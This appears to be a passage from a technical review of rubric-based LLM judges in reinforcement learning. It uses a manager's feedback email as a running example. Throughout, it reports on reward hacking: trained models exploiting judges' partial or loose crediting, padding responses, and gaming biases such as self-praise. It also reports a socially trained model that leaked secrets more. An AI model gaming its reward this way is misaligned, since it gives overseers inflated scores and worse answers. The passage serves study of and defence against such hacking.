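The judge has to interpret the rubric's wording, so an edit can shift its decisions on unclear cases in one direction. Suppose a developer changes "is considerate towards the reader" to "is courteous and considerate in tone". The two versions favour the same response on most requests, but the second emphasises phrasing, so the judge may now pass a politely worded Friday deadline. If requests like this make up 2% of a benchmark, a fall of 27.9 percentage points on them lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.6 points. The developer would probably dismiss this as noise,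 but a company that uses the judge mainly for sensitive feedback would see most of the 27.9-point fall.

Developers could test an edited rubric on cases from the domain where they plan to use it. They would also need to repeat the test after changing the judge, since GER-Eval shows that models apply the same criteria differently.

### Separate criteria or one overall judgement

Some of these faults would matter less if the judge assessed the response as a whole. The usual argument against this is the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence of it in human raters and of related effects in language models. In its main tests, judges assess one criterion at a time. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian Portuguese conversations, adds that only a strong judge can reliably combine many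 qualities into one score.

Splitting a judgement into parts can also make a judge miss what an answer leaves out. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested judges on whether a reference answer fully supported, partly supported or did not support a candidate answer. An answer that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported. One judge listed the candidate's claims and checked each, another applied a detailed rubric to the whole answer, and a third listed the reference's claims and checked whether the candidate covered them. The table shows their accuracy on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose answers have several parts.

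| Judge | Split the candidate | Whole answer, with rubric | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% |

When GPT-4.1 split the candidate answer into claims, it recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers. Every claim in an incomplete answer can be true, and the procedure doesn't make the judge look for what is missing. The rubric for the whole answer mentioned completeness, but the main instructions for splitting did not. However, Opus 4.6 still did better with the rubric under other wordings of both designs, including one that asked for completeness.

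On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are common misconceptions, splitting the candidate answer into claims did as well as the overall judgement or slightly better. Checking claims one at a time suits a test for false statements. The ASQA labels also favour strict judging, because Zhang made the incomplete answers by keeping half of the reference. When he relabelled 60 cases by a looser standard, splitting the answer did better than the overall judgement for every judge.

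Checking each sentence of the manager's drafts would catch a wrong figure but could miss that a draft never mentions last year's comparison. A rubric works more like the third design, because it lists what the feedback should contain and the judge looks for each item. The judge can then find omissions, but only those that the rubric's writer anticipated. An overall judgement is better when nobody can supply a good list, or when quality depends on how the parts fit together, provided the judge knows which qualities to consider.

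### Are human rubrics a fair standard?

RubricBench measures generated rubrics against human ones, so its results depend on how good and how representative the human rubrics are. Two annotators independently wrote a draft of each rubric. A senior reviewer then merged the drafts, kept only criteria that both supported, and removed anything subjective, ambiguous or non-essential. This makes the human rubrics easier to apply, but removes the annotators' disagreements from them.

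Some of those disagreements may concern the situation itself. If the annotators come from the two workplaces with opposite norms, they may agree only that the feedback must name both errors. The final rubric would then leave out the norms that the choice between the drafts depends on. If a model wrote "lets the colleague suggest a date", Zhang and colleagues' measure would count that as a hallucination, although people at one of the two workplaces would consider it essential.

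Human authors also make choices that others dispute. Aich and colleagues found that in 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics, the weights tended to contradict a panel's ranking of what was essential. The panel was five expert personas simulated by GPT-5.5, so this result shows that people and a model disagree but doesn't settle who is right. A more worrying finding is that, on average, a response could fail the lowest-weighted essential criterion and still keep 95% of its score. That figure relies on the panel only to identify which criteria are essential.

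People's success with the human rubrics shows that the criteria are usable and lead to the choices in the original datasets, but not that other annotators would have written the same criteria. In Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiment, training with rubrics generated from reference answers produced a slightly better model than training with physicians' rubrics. This suggests that having a human write the rubric matters less when the model that would otherwise write it can see an expert's answer.

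Zhang and colleagues report how well their matching procedure agreed with people, but not how much the two annotators' first drafts overlapped. The models' recall is hard to interpret without that figure. If the annotators recovered 90% of each other's criteria, a model that recovers 54% misses much of what people readily notice. If they recovered only 60%, the model is nearly as close to either annotator as they are to each other, and a rubric based on their consensus leaves out much of what each thought the situation called for.

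## What a model learns when trained against judges and rubrics

Most of the tests so far gave judges a fixed set of responses. In training, a judge's verdicts also affect which responses it grades next. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* points out that mistakes in applying a rubric to a fixed set only add noise, but any systematic mistake during training becomes an incentive for the model being trained.

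Suppose a judge rates every draft of the manager's feedback correctly, except that it wrongly accepts as considerate any draft that offers sympathy and then demands a corrected version by Friday. If 1 in 100 of the starting model's drafts do this, the judge is 99% accurate. Training makes these drafts more common because they score well. Once half the drafts do this, the same judge is 50% accurate.

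### Errors about the best answers

Some errors do much more damage than others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, start from a known result about the usual training objective, where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The ideal trained model gives each response a probability proportional to

(probability before training) × e^(score / β)

Suppose 1% of drafts wrongly score 0.2 above all the others, and β is 0.05. Training multiplies the odds of these drafts by e⁴, or about 55, so they make up 36% of what the trained model writes. If β is half as large, they make up 97%.

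Because the factor grows exponentially with the score, a reward model that confuses good responses with excellent ones does much more harm than one that confuses bad responses with mediocre ones. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, 63% of the trained model's output comes from the top tenth of responses by score, and less than 1% comes from the bottom half. The researchers calculate that ranking only the top tenth correctly is enough to come close to the best possible result after a moderate amount of training. Their proof assumes that equally good responses always get equal scores, so it doesn't cover reward models with biases such as a preference for length.

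Strong responses often get the same score on a rubric, so the researchers show GPT-4.1 the current rubric and two strong responses, and ask it to revise the rubric to distinguish between them. They then rescore all the candidate responses, take the new top two and repeat. In one medical case, two responses tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one response met.

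One experiment trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,000 medical prompts, using rubrics refined in different ways. The table shows the trained models' HealthBench scores and how often they beat a strong model of the same size.

| Comparisons used to refine the rubric | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One pair of good responses | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One pair of excellent responses | 26.5% | 0.316 |
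| Four pairs of excellent responses | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four pairs of excellent responses from various models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Better rubrics also delayed over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls. With the initial rubrics, or rubrics refined on a single pair, the win rate dropped sharply after about 60 training steps. With the most refined rubrics, it dropped only after about 160.

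This is good evidence for rubrics, but GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged which responses won, so some of the gain may reflect GPT-4.1's preferences. The refined rubrics also still often failed to separate strong responses. On a sample of pairs, their accuracy rose from 40.3% to 47.9%, with ties counted as errors.

Only 4.5% of the revisions added rules that depended on a condition or on the context. The largest group, at 16.7%, required explicit statements or justifications.

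### Judge errors during training

When a model trained against a rubric gets worse, either the judge misapplied the rubric or the rubric left something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these causes. One judge supplied the reward during training, then a panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses against the same rubrics. Any disagreement between the training judge and the panel must come from how the judges applied the rubric. The panel also compared responses without the rubric, and a difference between its verdicts with and without the rubric suggests a fault in the rubric.

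The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. For each set, they used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, in one run and a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, in another. The weak judge agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria, and the strong one on 92.1%, when grading responses the model wrote before this training. Many developers would accept the weak judge at that level of agreement, especially since the strong one costs much more to run.

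Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the trained model had just started to get credit. They calculated

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If a model gains credit for criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the credit for the one with weight 3, the rate is 3 out of 10, or 30%. A credit counts toward the rate only if every judge on the panel rejects it, so the measure probably understates the problem.

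| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

In the medical run with the weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel thought were wrongly credited rose from 39% at the start to 65% by the end. The rise is better evidence than the starting figure that training was steering the model towards the judge's errors. A judge's mistakes are partly random, so newly credited criteria will include many mistakes even if the model hasn't changed. The pattern was the same for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

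HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, provided a partly independent check. The model trained with the weak judge peaked on this benchmark at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

The researchers then sorted about 53,000 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. The examples in the table are invented for the manager's rubric.

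| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for both errors, and the draft names one |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a choice of date, and the judge infers one from the friendly tone |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the missing comparison with last year, and the draft merely mentions last year's report |

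GPT-5.4 described the mistakes before the researchers grouped them, so the categories partly depend on one model's descriptions. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion in each category was nearly the same for both.

All three mistakes replace a specific requirement with a more general one. A rubric may require a response to address what this colleague needs, but a judge that accepts any friendly remark will apply it as if it required only friendliness. The most common fault, at 32.9% of cases, was accepting a response that met only half of a two-part requirement. Compound criteria, such as the one about plain criticism and condolences, are vulnerable to this.

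### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

A strong judge removes most of these errors, but training with one doesn't necessarily produce a better model. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model before and after training with the strong judge. The panel judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

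The panel also rated both models' responses on five qualities, from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by about 1. All three judges agreed on the direction of these changes.

The strong judge still helped. Without the rubric, overall quality fell by 2.26 points for the medical model trained with the weak judge and by 0.95 for the one trained with the strong judge. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. But even in science, the model trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version.

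The researchers think the rubrics focus too much on what to include and too little on what to avoid. They classified about 13,000 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that check whether claims are true, or that forbid something, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Its responses became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

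This fits how such a rubric works, because if every criterion rewards including something, adding text can never lower the score. Under the manager's rubric, a draft can earn all 14 points, then add three paragraphs on coping with grief and mention an error that isn't in the report. It still scores 14, because no criterion covers either addition. A longer draft also has more chances to meet a criterion by luck. Situations often call for restraint, but an author who lists what a good draft contains is unlikely to think of what it should leave out.

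The explanation is unproven. Gains on the first kind of criterion came with longer and less accurate responses, but the researchers didn't test the cause directly by rebalancing the weights and training again. They also ran each configuration only once.

The comparison relies on language models as judges. The researchers had checked the panel against medical and scientific experts, but only on verdicts about single criteria, so it isn't known whether physicians would also prefer the untrained model. The ratings also covered conciseness and relevance, which may have made the judges less tolerant of long answers. But such judges usually favour longer answers, so length bias is a less likely explanation for their preference for the shorter ones here.

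### Dating the start of reward hacking

In ordinary training, nobody can observe the true quality of a response, so it is hard to say when reward hacking begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

Reward hacking is then the period when the average bias term rises while average true quality stays flat or falls. The experiment adds a bias deliberately so that both terms can be measured. One judge grades responses against the rubric as usual. A second judge adds half a point when it detects a chosen feature, such as self-praise in the response. The first judge's score stands in for true quality, although it has biases of its own.

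To date the start of hacking, the researchers track the average gap between the scores with and without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring responses that contain the feature. They date it to the first step at which both signals, after smoothing, exceed their thresholds. They repeat this for 12 pairs of thresholds and take the most common step.

The experiments covered four biases on two tasks with Qwen3-4B. Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It never appeared in the other two, perhaps because the model too rarely produced the feature the judge favoured. On the health task, training without any added bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, whereas training with a bias towards self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

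Hacking started sooner when the feature tended to accompany good answers early in training. The researchers measured this with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in good answers than in poor ones. On the instruction-following task, a bias towards particular words had an odds ratio of 1.09, and hacking began at step 116. For self-praise, the ratio was 0.53, and hacking began at step 478. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but a plausible reason is that when a feature accompanies good answers, training reinforces it before the bias has had much effect.

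That would make signs of sensitivity to context especially easy to exploit. Suppose that early in training, 40% of considerate drafts contain a sentence of condolence, compared with 25% of other drafts. The odds of finding one are 0.67 and 0.33, a ratio of 2. A judge that scores condolences slightly too high would reward a feature that training was already making more common. The model might soon write such sentences whether or not they help.

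Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign, which needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, have it write responses, and calculate

gap = (average log-probability of this text without the rubric) − (average log-probability with it)

The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model learns to write without the rubric as it would with it. Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped improving around when the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training. But it measures how well the model has learned the rubric, so it probably won't show what the rubric leaves out.

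### Predicting which fault a model will exploit

A judge may have dozens of faults, and a developer with limited time would like to know which ones matter. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict this before training from two quantities. One is how often the starting model produces a given kind of bad answer. The other is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Their product, multiplied by the number of responses per training step, is the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses:

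exposure = responses per step × (rate of production) × (rate of wrongful acceptance)

Suppose a run uses 256 responses per step. A fault that appears in 0.5% of responses and that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 1.15, while one that appears in 4% of responses and that the judge accepts 30% of the time has an exposure of 3.07. The model is more likely to exploit the second fault, but a check of the judge alone would flag the first.

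The researchers tested this on mathematics problems with seven judges and 14 known kinds of empty answer that fool some judges. A small model exploited a fault in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first fault it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest rate of wrongful acceptance in only 6 and the highest rate of production in only 2. In six further runs, the researchers chose pairs of faults for which exposure disagreed with one of the other two measures, and exposure predicted correctly in all six.

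General accuracy did not reliably predict which judges were safe. One judge, fine-tuned from another, was more accurate than the original on ordinary answers (97.9% compared with 93.3%) but accepted some kinds of empty answer far more often. On hard problems, models exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

Every case of exploitation happened on problems that the model seldom solved. In GRPO, a response that fools the judge is reinforced much more strongly when nearly all the others in its group fail than when most succeed. A trick that the judge accepted carried about 2.6 times as much weight on hard problems as on easy ones. If this holds more widely, hacking may begin in unusual situations, because good answers are rare there.

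The experiment is very different from the manager's request, though. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and its answers were whole numbers. It almost never produced the bad answers on its own, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples of them. The method also predicts only which fault the model will exploit first, and in several runs a fault with a higher acceptance rate took over later. A developer also has to think of a fault before calculating its exposure.

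### Repairing the reward

One remedy is to remove the judge wherever possible. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* has a language model extract a value from the response, and a program then compares that value with the right answer. The extracting model isn't given the right answer, so it can't copy it by mistake. This method could check the sales total in the manager's draft, but not the draft's tone.

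In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the judge but drop a random 30 to 50% of each rubric's criteria at each training step. They score all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable, and they use the full rubric for evaluation.

Dropping criteria at random is intended to work through the noise it adds to the reward. Suppose each criterion is kept with probability one half, independently of the others. One draft leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. Both keep an average lead of 2 points, but the first draft's lead is either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. A draft that relies on one criterion therefore gets a less steady reward than one that is better in several ways. The researchers offer this as motivation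 and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

A stronger judge that took no part in training, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was used to track quality. Without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics peaked at 31.2% on HealthBench's harder prompts at about step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for it kept rising to 72%. The table shows the stronger judge's average scores from late in training (steps 400 to 600).

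| Model size | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 50% dropout | Science, no dropout | Science, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The 8-billion-parameter science model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. The peaks were about the same, so a developer who could recognise the peak and stop training there would gain little from dropout. Dropping groups of similar criteria together worked better than dropping criteria one by one, because when only one is dropped, a near-duplicate often remains and keeps rewarding the same trick.

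HealthBench labels some criteria as tests of context-awareness. At the end of the comparison, the 8-billion-parameter model met 31.3% of these without dropout and 44.0% with half the criteria ignored, the largest gain of any category. The same change raised the 4-billion-parameter model only from 34.0% to 34.5%, and it met 26.7% when the researchers ignored 30% of the criteria. They ran each setting only once, so the gain at 8 billion parameters may be partly luck.

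In the same experiments, POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which responses differ, scored 27.0 on the medical test, below the 28.2 of ordinary training. The training judge also wrongly credited more criteria than in any other run. Perhaps the criteria that best separate responses are often the ones the model is learning to exploit. POW3R's best score during training was close to that of the ordinary run, so its earlier advantage in speed may still be useful to developers who stop training in time.

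Dropout does not fix omissions in the rubric. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for them before training begins. A language model reads the prompt and its rubric and tries to write a bad response that would get full marks. If it succeeds and a separate judge confirms that the response has a serious defect, another model revises the rubric so that the response fails. The system accepts the revision only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

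The method in effect automates half of Sadler's test by searching for poor work that scores well on every criterion. If the attacker wrote the draft that blames the errors on the colleague's grief, the repaired rubric would forbid assigning that blame. Because the attacker looks for faults that should lower the score, the method could also correct some of the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues describe.

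Across nine sets of labelled response pairs, rubrics from this method picked the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt and 74.0% for the best alternative, the method from *Chasing the Tail*. Both parts of the attack were necessary for this accuracy, which fell to 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing a response, and to 72.8% when it wrote a response without trying to make it bad. The rubrics hardly grew, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

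The researchers then trained three models with each kind of rubric. Those trained with the repaired rubrics had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, although the margins were often small. One 7-billion-parameter model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.9% before training to 31.9% with rubrics from *Chasing the Tail* and 33.6% with the repaired ones. The gains remained after corrections for length and formatting, which is indirect evidence of less hacking. Unlike the dropout experiments, the main experiments didn't track true quality over a long training run.

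The attacker still can't find omissions that depend on facts missing from the prompt, such as the colleague's dislike of private matters in work emails. If the judge that confirms defects is wrong about what a community considers rude, the repair adds that mistake to the rubric.

### A reward that depends on context and a model that does not

Even a flawless reward may not produce the intended behaviour. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on recipes with a list of five forbidden ingredients. One reward favoured leaving the ingredients out when a prompt asked what the model itself would use, and including them when it asked what a chef would use. A program searched the text for the ingredients, so the reward didn't depend on a judge that could be fooled or a vague criterion that could be misread.

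For comparison, another version of the reward penalised the ingredients whatever the question. The table shows how the models answered about 100 new dishes.

| Training | Leaves out all five in its own recipe | Names at least one for a chef |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 93.0% |
| Reward for leaving them out everywhere | 91.7% | 13.7% |
| Reward that depends on the question | 3.0% | 91.0% |

The model trained with the reward that ignored context learned to leave the ingredients out of its own recipes, but it also stopped saying what a chef would use. The model trained with the reward that took account of context ended up about where it had started, including the ingredients both in its own recipes and when asked what a chef would use. During training, whenever the model got better at leaving the ingredients out of its own recipes, it got worse at including them in a chef's, and neither ability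 improved for long.

Agarwal's explanation is that the two rewards pull on the same words in opposite directions, and that the model never learned to use the question to decide between them. A simplified picture shows how that could happen. Let s be the model's general tendency to leave the ingredients out, and d an adjustment for the question:

tendency in its own recipe = s + k × d

tendency in a chef's recipe = s − k × d

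Here k is how strongly the network already represents the difference between the two questions. One reward pushes s up and the other pushes it down, while both push d up. Each push on d is proportional to k, and its effect on the tendency is multiplied by k again, so if k is 0.1, the difference in tendency between the two questions grows only 1% as fast as a push on s alone would move the general tendency. The opposing pushes on s seldom cancel exactly at each step, so the model swings back and forth long before it learns the distinction.

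If this explanation is right, a longer run might have succeeded. The experiment used one model, two runs, 300 dishes and a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. It shows that a context-sensitive reward can fail to produce a context-sensitive model, but not how often this happens. Agarwal suggests putting both questions into a single training example, so the model has to treat them differently within one answer.

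With rubrics, this can also happen without any failure of learning. A draft that meets all four of the manager's criteria also gets full marks under the shorter rubric for a colleague who has not been away, which requires only the errors and a date. The rewards depend on context, but a model can still get full marks in both situations by always writing the same draft, including a "welcome back" that makes no sense to someone who never left.

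GRPO would not correct this, because it does not compare the model's behaviour across prompts. The shorter rubric would need a criterion against irrelevant sympathy, but criteria of that kind carried less than a tenth of the weight in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined.

Average reward can also hide failures in rare situations. If one feedback request in 50 involves a bereavement, a model that always writes the blunt draft makes the right choice 98% of the time, and its average reward will be high. To find the fault, a developer would have to give the trained model the same request with and without the bereavement and compare the two drafts.

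## Can these rewards follow norms that depend on history and community?

Suppose the manager lets the assistant discuss the report with the colleague by chat, and the assistant opens by asking how the past month has been. The question doesn't help correct the sales total, but it may be why, five turns later, the colleague agrees to a date. If the colleague has just said they would rather not talk about the past month, the same question is rude. In the workplace where people expect plain dealing, it may be unwelcome at any point.

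The reward for each turn in this conversation has to depend on what came before and after it, and on the norms of the people involved. A judge could trace the effect of every remark correctly and still apply another workplace's standards of politeness.

### Credit from the whole conversation

SOTOPIA is a simulated environment in which two language models play characters with private goals, such as persuading a friend to watch a comedy. A judge then scores each character from 0 to 10 on how far it achieved its goal. The judge also scores six other qualities, including the effect on the relationship and whether the character gave away a secret. These scores cover the whole conversation, so they don't show which remarks helped.

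To find out, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, have GPT-4o read the finished conversation and estimate each utterance's contribution, A, as a number between 0 and 1. With G as the final goal score,

reward for the utterance = G × A

If the chat with the colleague scores 9 and the opening question's contribution is 0.5, the question's reward is 4.5. With the same contribution in a chat that scores 2, its reward is 1.

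The researchers repeat this for the relationship and for knowledge (whether the character learned something new). They rescale the three rewards to between 0 and 1 and average them. The figures below are invented.

| Utterance | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks how the month has been | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Demands a corrected version by Friday | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

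During reinforcement learning, the trained model writes single turns and nobody finishes the conversation, so the turns can't be judged with hindsight. The researchers therefore train a 7-billion-parameter scalar reward model to predict GPT-4o's labels from the utterance, the speaker's goal and the earlier turns. Because training minimises squared error, the best prediction is the average label over the ways in which similar conversations continued. If the opening question earned 0.8 in six of ten such conversations and 0.3 in the other four, the reward model should predict 0.6. It can use any sign in the earlier turns of how the colleague will react, but it averages over whatever those turns don't reveal, such as the workplace.

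To test the value of hindsight, Yu and colleagues also had labels assigned using only the earlier turns. Their Qwen2.5-7B model scored 6.76 for goals on 14 hard scenarios after learning to imitate GPT-4o's conversations. Reinforcement learning with the past-only labels left it at 6.69, while the whole-conversation labels raised it to 7.81. This is good evidence that a turn's value depends on what follows, and that a reward model can learn to anticipate some of it. Dividing the credit among utterances also matters, since the score fell to 5.61 when every utterance received the full final score.

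### What people saw

GPT-4o labelled the utterances and also judged the trained models, so some of the improvement could reflect its own preferences. People also rated 28 conversations for each method without knowing which method was used.

| Training | Goal score from GPT-4o | Goal score from people |
|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-π, an earlier method | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Reward for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
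| Reward for goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

The total improvement was about half as large in people's scores as in GPT-4o's. Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards raised GPT-4o's score by 0.60 but people's by only 0.09, and with so few conversations, that 0.09 could easily be chance.

Four other language models also gave higher scores to the model trained on all three rewards, and Yu and colleagues conclude that it had not hacked its reward. But different language models can share a bias that people don't have. The trained model's utterances averaged 77 words, compared with 37 after training by imitation alone, and language-model judges often score longer text higher.

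The trained model also kept secrets less well. On SOTOPIA's scale, 0 means a character revealed nothing and −10 means it leaked something critical. Across all 90 scenarios, the average fell from −0.09 after imitation to −0.61 after training on the three rewards. Training on the relationship reward alone or the knowledge reward alone gave −0.03. Perhaps a model rewarded for both closeness and exchanging information learns to confide. None of the three rewards penalized revealing secrets. An assistant trained this way might well bring up private matters with a colleague who hates that.

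### Criteria that change during a conversation

The rubrics in earlier sections applied to one response, even when developers updated them during training. In *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a judge model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, writes new criteria for every turn. It reads the scenario, both characters' profiles, the speaker's goal, the conversation so far and the new reply, then writes two to four pass-or-fail criteria for each of six dimensions. The score for each dimension is the share of its criteria that the reply passes.

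The judge also sets the weight of each dimension. It infers whether the conversation is in an early, middle or late stage and adjusts a standard set of weights for the turn. No dimension may receive more than half the total weight. The weights are meant to favour rapport early, progress in the middle, and a balance of the two at the end.

The table uses early and late weights from a simpler fixed schedule that the researchers also tested. The pass rates are invented and stay the same at both stages to isolate the effect of the weights.

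| Dimension | Early weight | Late weight | Asks about the month | Demands Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal advancement | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 1 |
| Strategic positioning | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Relational attunement | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| Persona consistency | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
| Contextual coherence | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Turn quality | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Total, early weights | | | 0.85 | 0.65 |
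| Total, late weights | | | 0.575 | 0.775 |

The question wins early and the demand wins late.

This design loses an advantage of an ordinary rubric because the judge writes the criteria after reading the reply, and may choose ones that suit its first impression. The judge may also write different criteria for two alternative replies to the colleague, and then passing three out of four doesn't mean the same thing for both.

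### Credit for what a turn makes possible

Criteria for a single turn can't capture its later effects, so Wang and colleagues add a reward for the outcome at the end. They train with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that uses a second network to estimate the total reward still to come. If V is that estimate, the basic credit for a turn is

credit = reward for the turn + 0.95 × V(after the reply) − V(before the turn)

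The researchers multiply turn scores by 0.3, so the opening question's 0.85 becomes 0.255. Suppose V is 2.0 beforehand. If the colleague answers warmly and V rises to 2.2, the credit is 0.255 + (0.95 × 2.2) − 2.0, or about 0.35. If the colleague withdraws and V falls to 1.5, the credit is about −0.32. The judge gave the question the same score both times, but the colleague's reaction decides whether training encourages it. The full method also adds a shrinking share of the credits from later turns.

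GRPO has no such estimate. It compares rewards with a group average, even though the sixth turn may be a negotiation in one conversation and an apology in another. With the same rewards and starting model, training with GRPO produced a model that reached 53.4% of goals, while training with PPO produced one that reached 63.3%.

The next table shows how much the design of the reward mattered for Qwen2.5-7B in conversations with GPT-5.5.

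| Reward during training | Goals reached | Change in relationship (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 52.5% | 0.458 |
| Outcome only | 53.2% | 0.460 |
| Turn scores with equal weights | 58.7% | 0.472 |
| Turn scores with a fixed schedule by stage | 60.4% | 0.487 |
| Turn scores with one tuned set of weights | 60.9% | 0.468 |
| Turn scores with weights the judge adjusts | 63.3% | 0.516 |

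About half of the gain over outcome-only training came simply from scoring individual turns. The fixed schedule by stage led to slightly fewer goals being reached than a single tuned set of weights, so setting weights by stage alone is not enough. The judge's adjustments helped more, perhaps because they depend on what the other person has just said. The researchers repeated the evaluations five times but don't report repeating the training, so differences of two or three points are uncertain.

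Across four benchmarks and four starting models, SocialRL raised goal achievement by 9.2 percentage points on average. But in the 14 hard scenarios with GPT-5.5 as the other speaker, Qwen3-8B's goal score fell from 6.58 to 5.94 out of 10, and Gemma 3 4B's fell from 7.05 to 6.22.

The same model may also have judged both the training and the evaluation. Wang and colleagues name only DeepSeek-v4-flash as their judge for outcomes, and don't specify whether it supplied both the final reward and the test scores. It gives some reassurance that, on a sample of 100 conversations, the automatic scores correlated with the average of three human annotators at 0.82 for single turns, 0.93 for goals and 0.95 for relationships. But agreement on that sample doesn't rule out errors that training could exploit.

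These conversations usually lasted 10 to 20 turns, and the researchers list "memory decay in very long dialogues" as a remaining problem. Ghate and colleagues' results with long user profiles suggest that the judge may also have trouble with long histories.

### Turn scores and whole-conversation scores

Emotional support provides a more direct comparison of the two kinds of score. In *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays a distressed user, and three numbers represent how much the user still needs understanding, comfort and encouragement to act. A judge estimates how each reply changes these numbers. The reward is the resulting fall in the distance from zero, where every need has been met:

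distance = √(x² + y² + z²)

reward = distance before the reply − distance after it

Suppose the colleague needs 3 units of understanding and 4 of comfort, which gives a distance of 5. Reducing the need for comfort by one unit earns a reward of 0.76, while reducing the need for understanding by one unit earns 0.53. The better reply depends on which need is greater at that point, and therefore on what the assistant has already said.

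Adding up the rewards for a whole conversation discards this information. Each distance in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so everything cancels except the first distance and the last. Consider two conversations that both start at 5 and end at 2:

| Conversation | Distances | Reward for each reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| Hurtful, then repaired | 5, 7, 4, 2 | −2, 3, 2 | 3 |

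A method that uses only the total will reinforce the hurtful first reply as strongly as the steady one. A method that uses only immediate rewards will discourage the hurtful reply, but it will also undervalue an opening question whose benefit comes later. MICA therefore combines the immediate reward with the sum of that reward and all later ones, discounted by 5% per turn. The discounted sum alone would barely separate the two replies, scoring the hurtful one 2.66 and the steady one 2.85.

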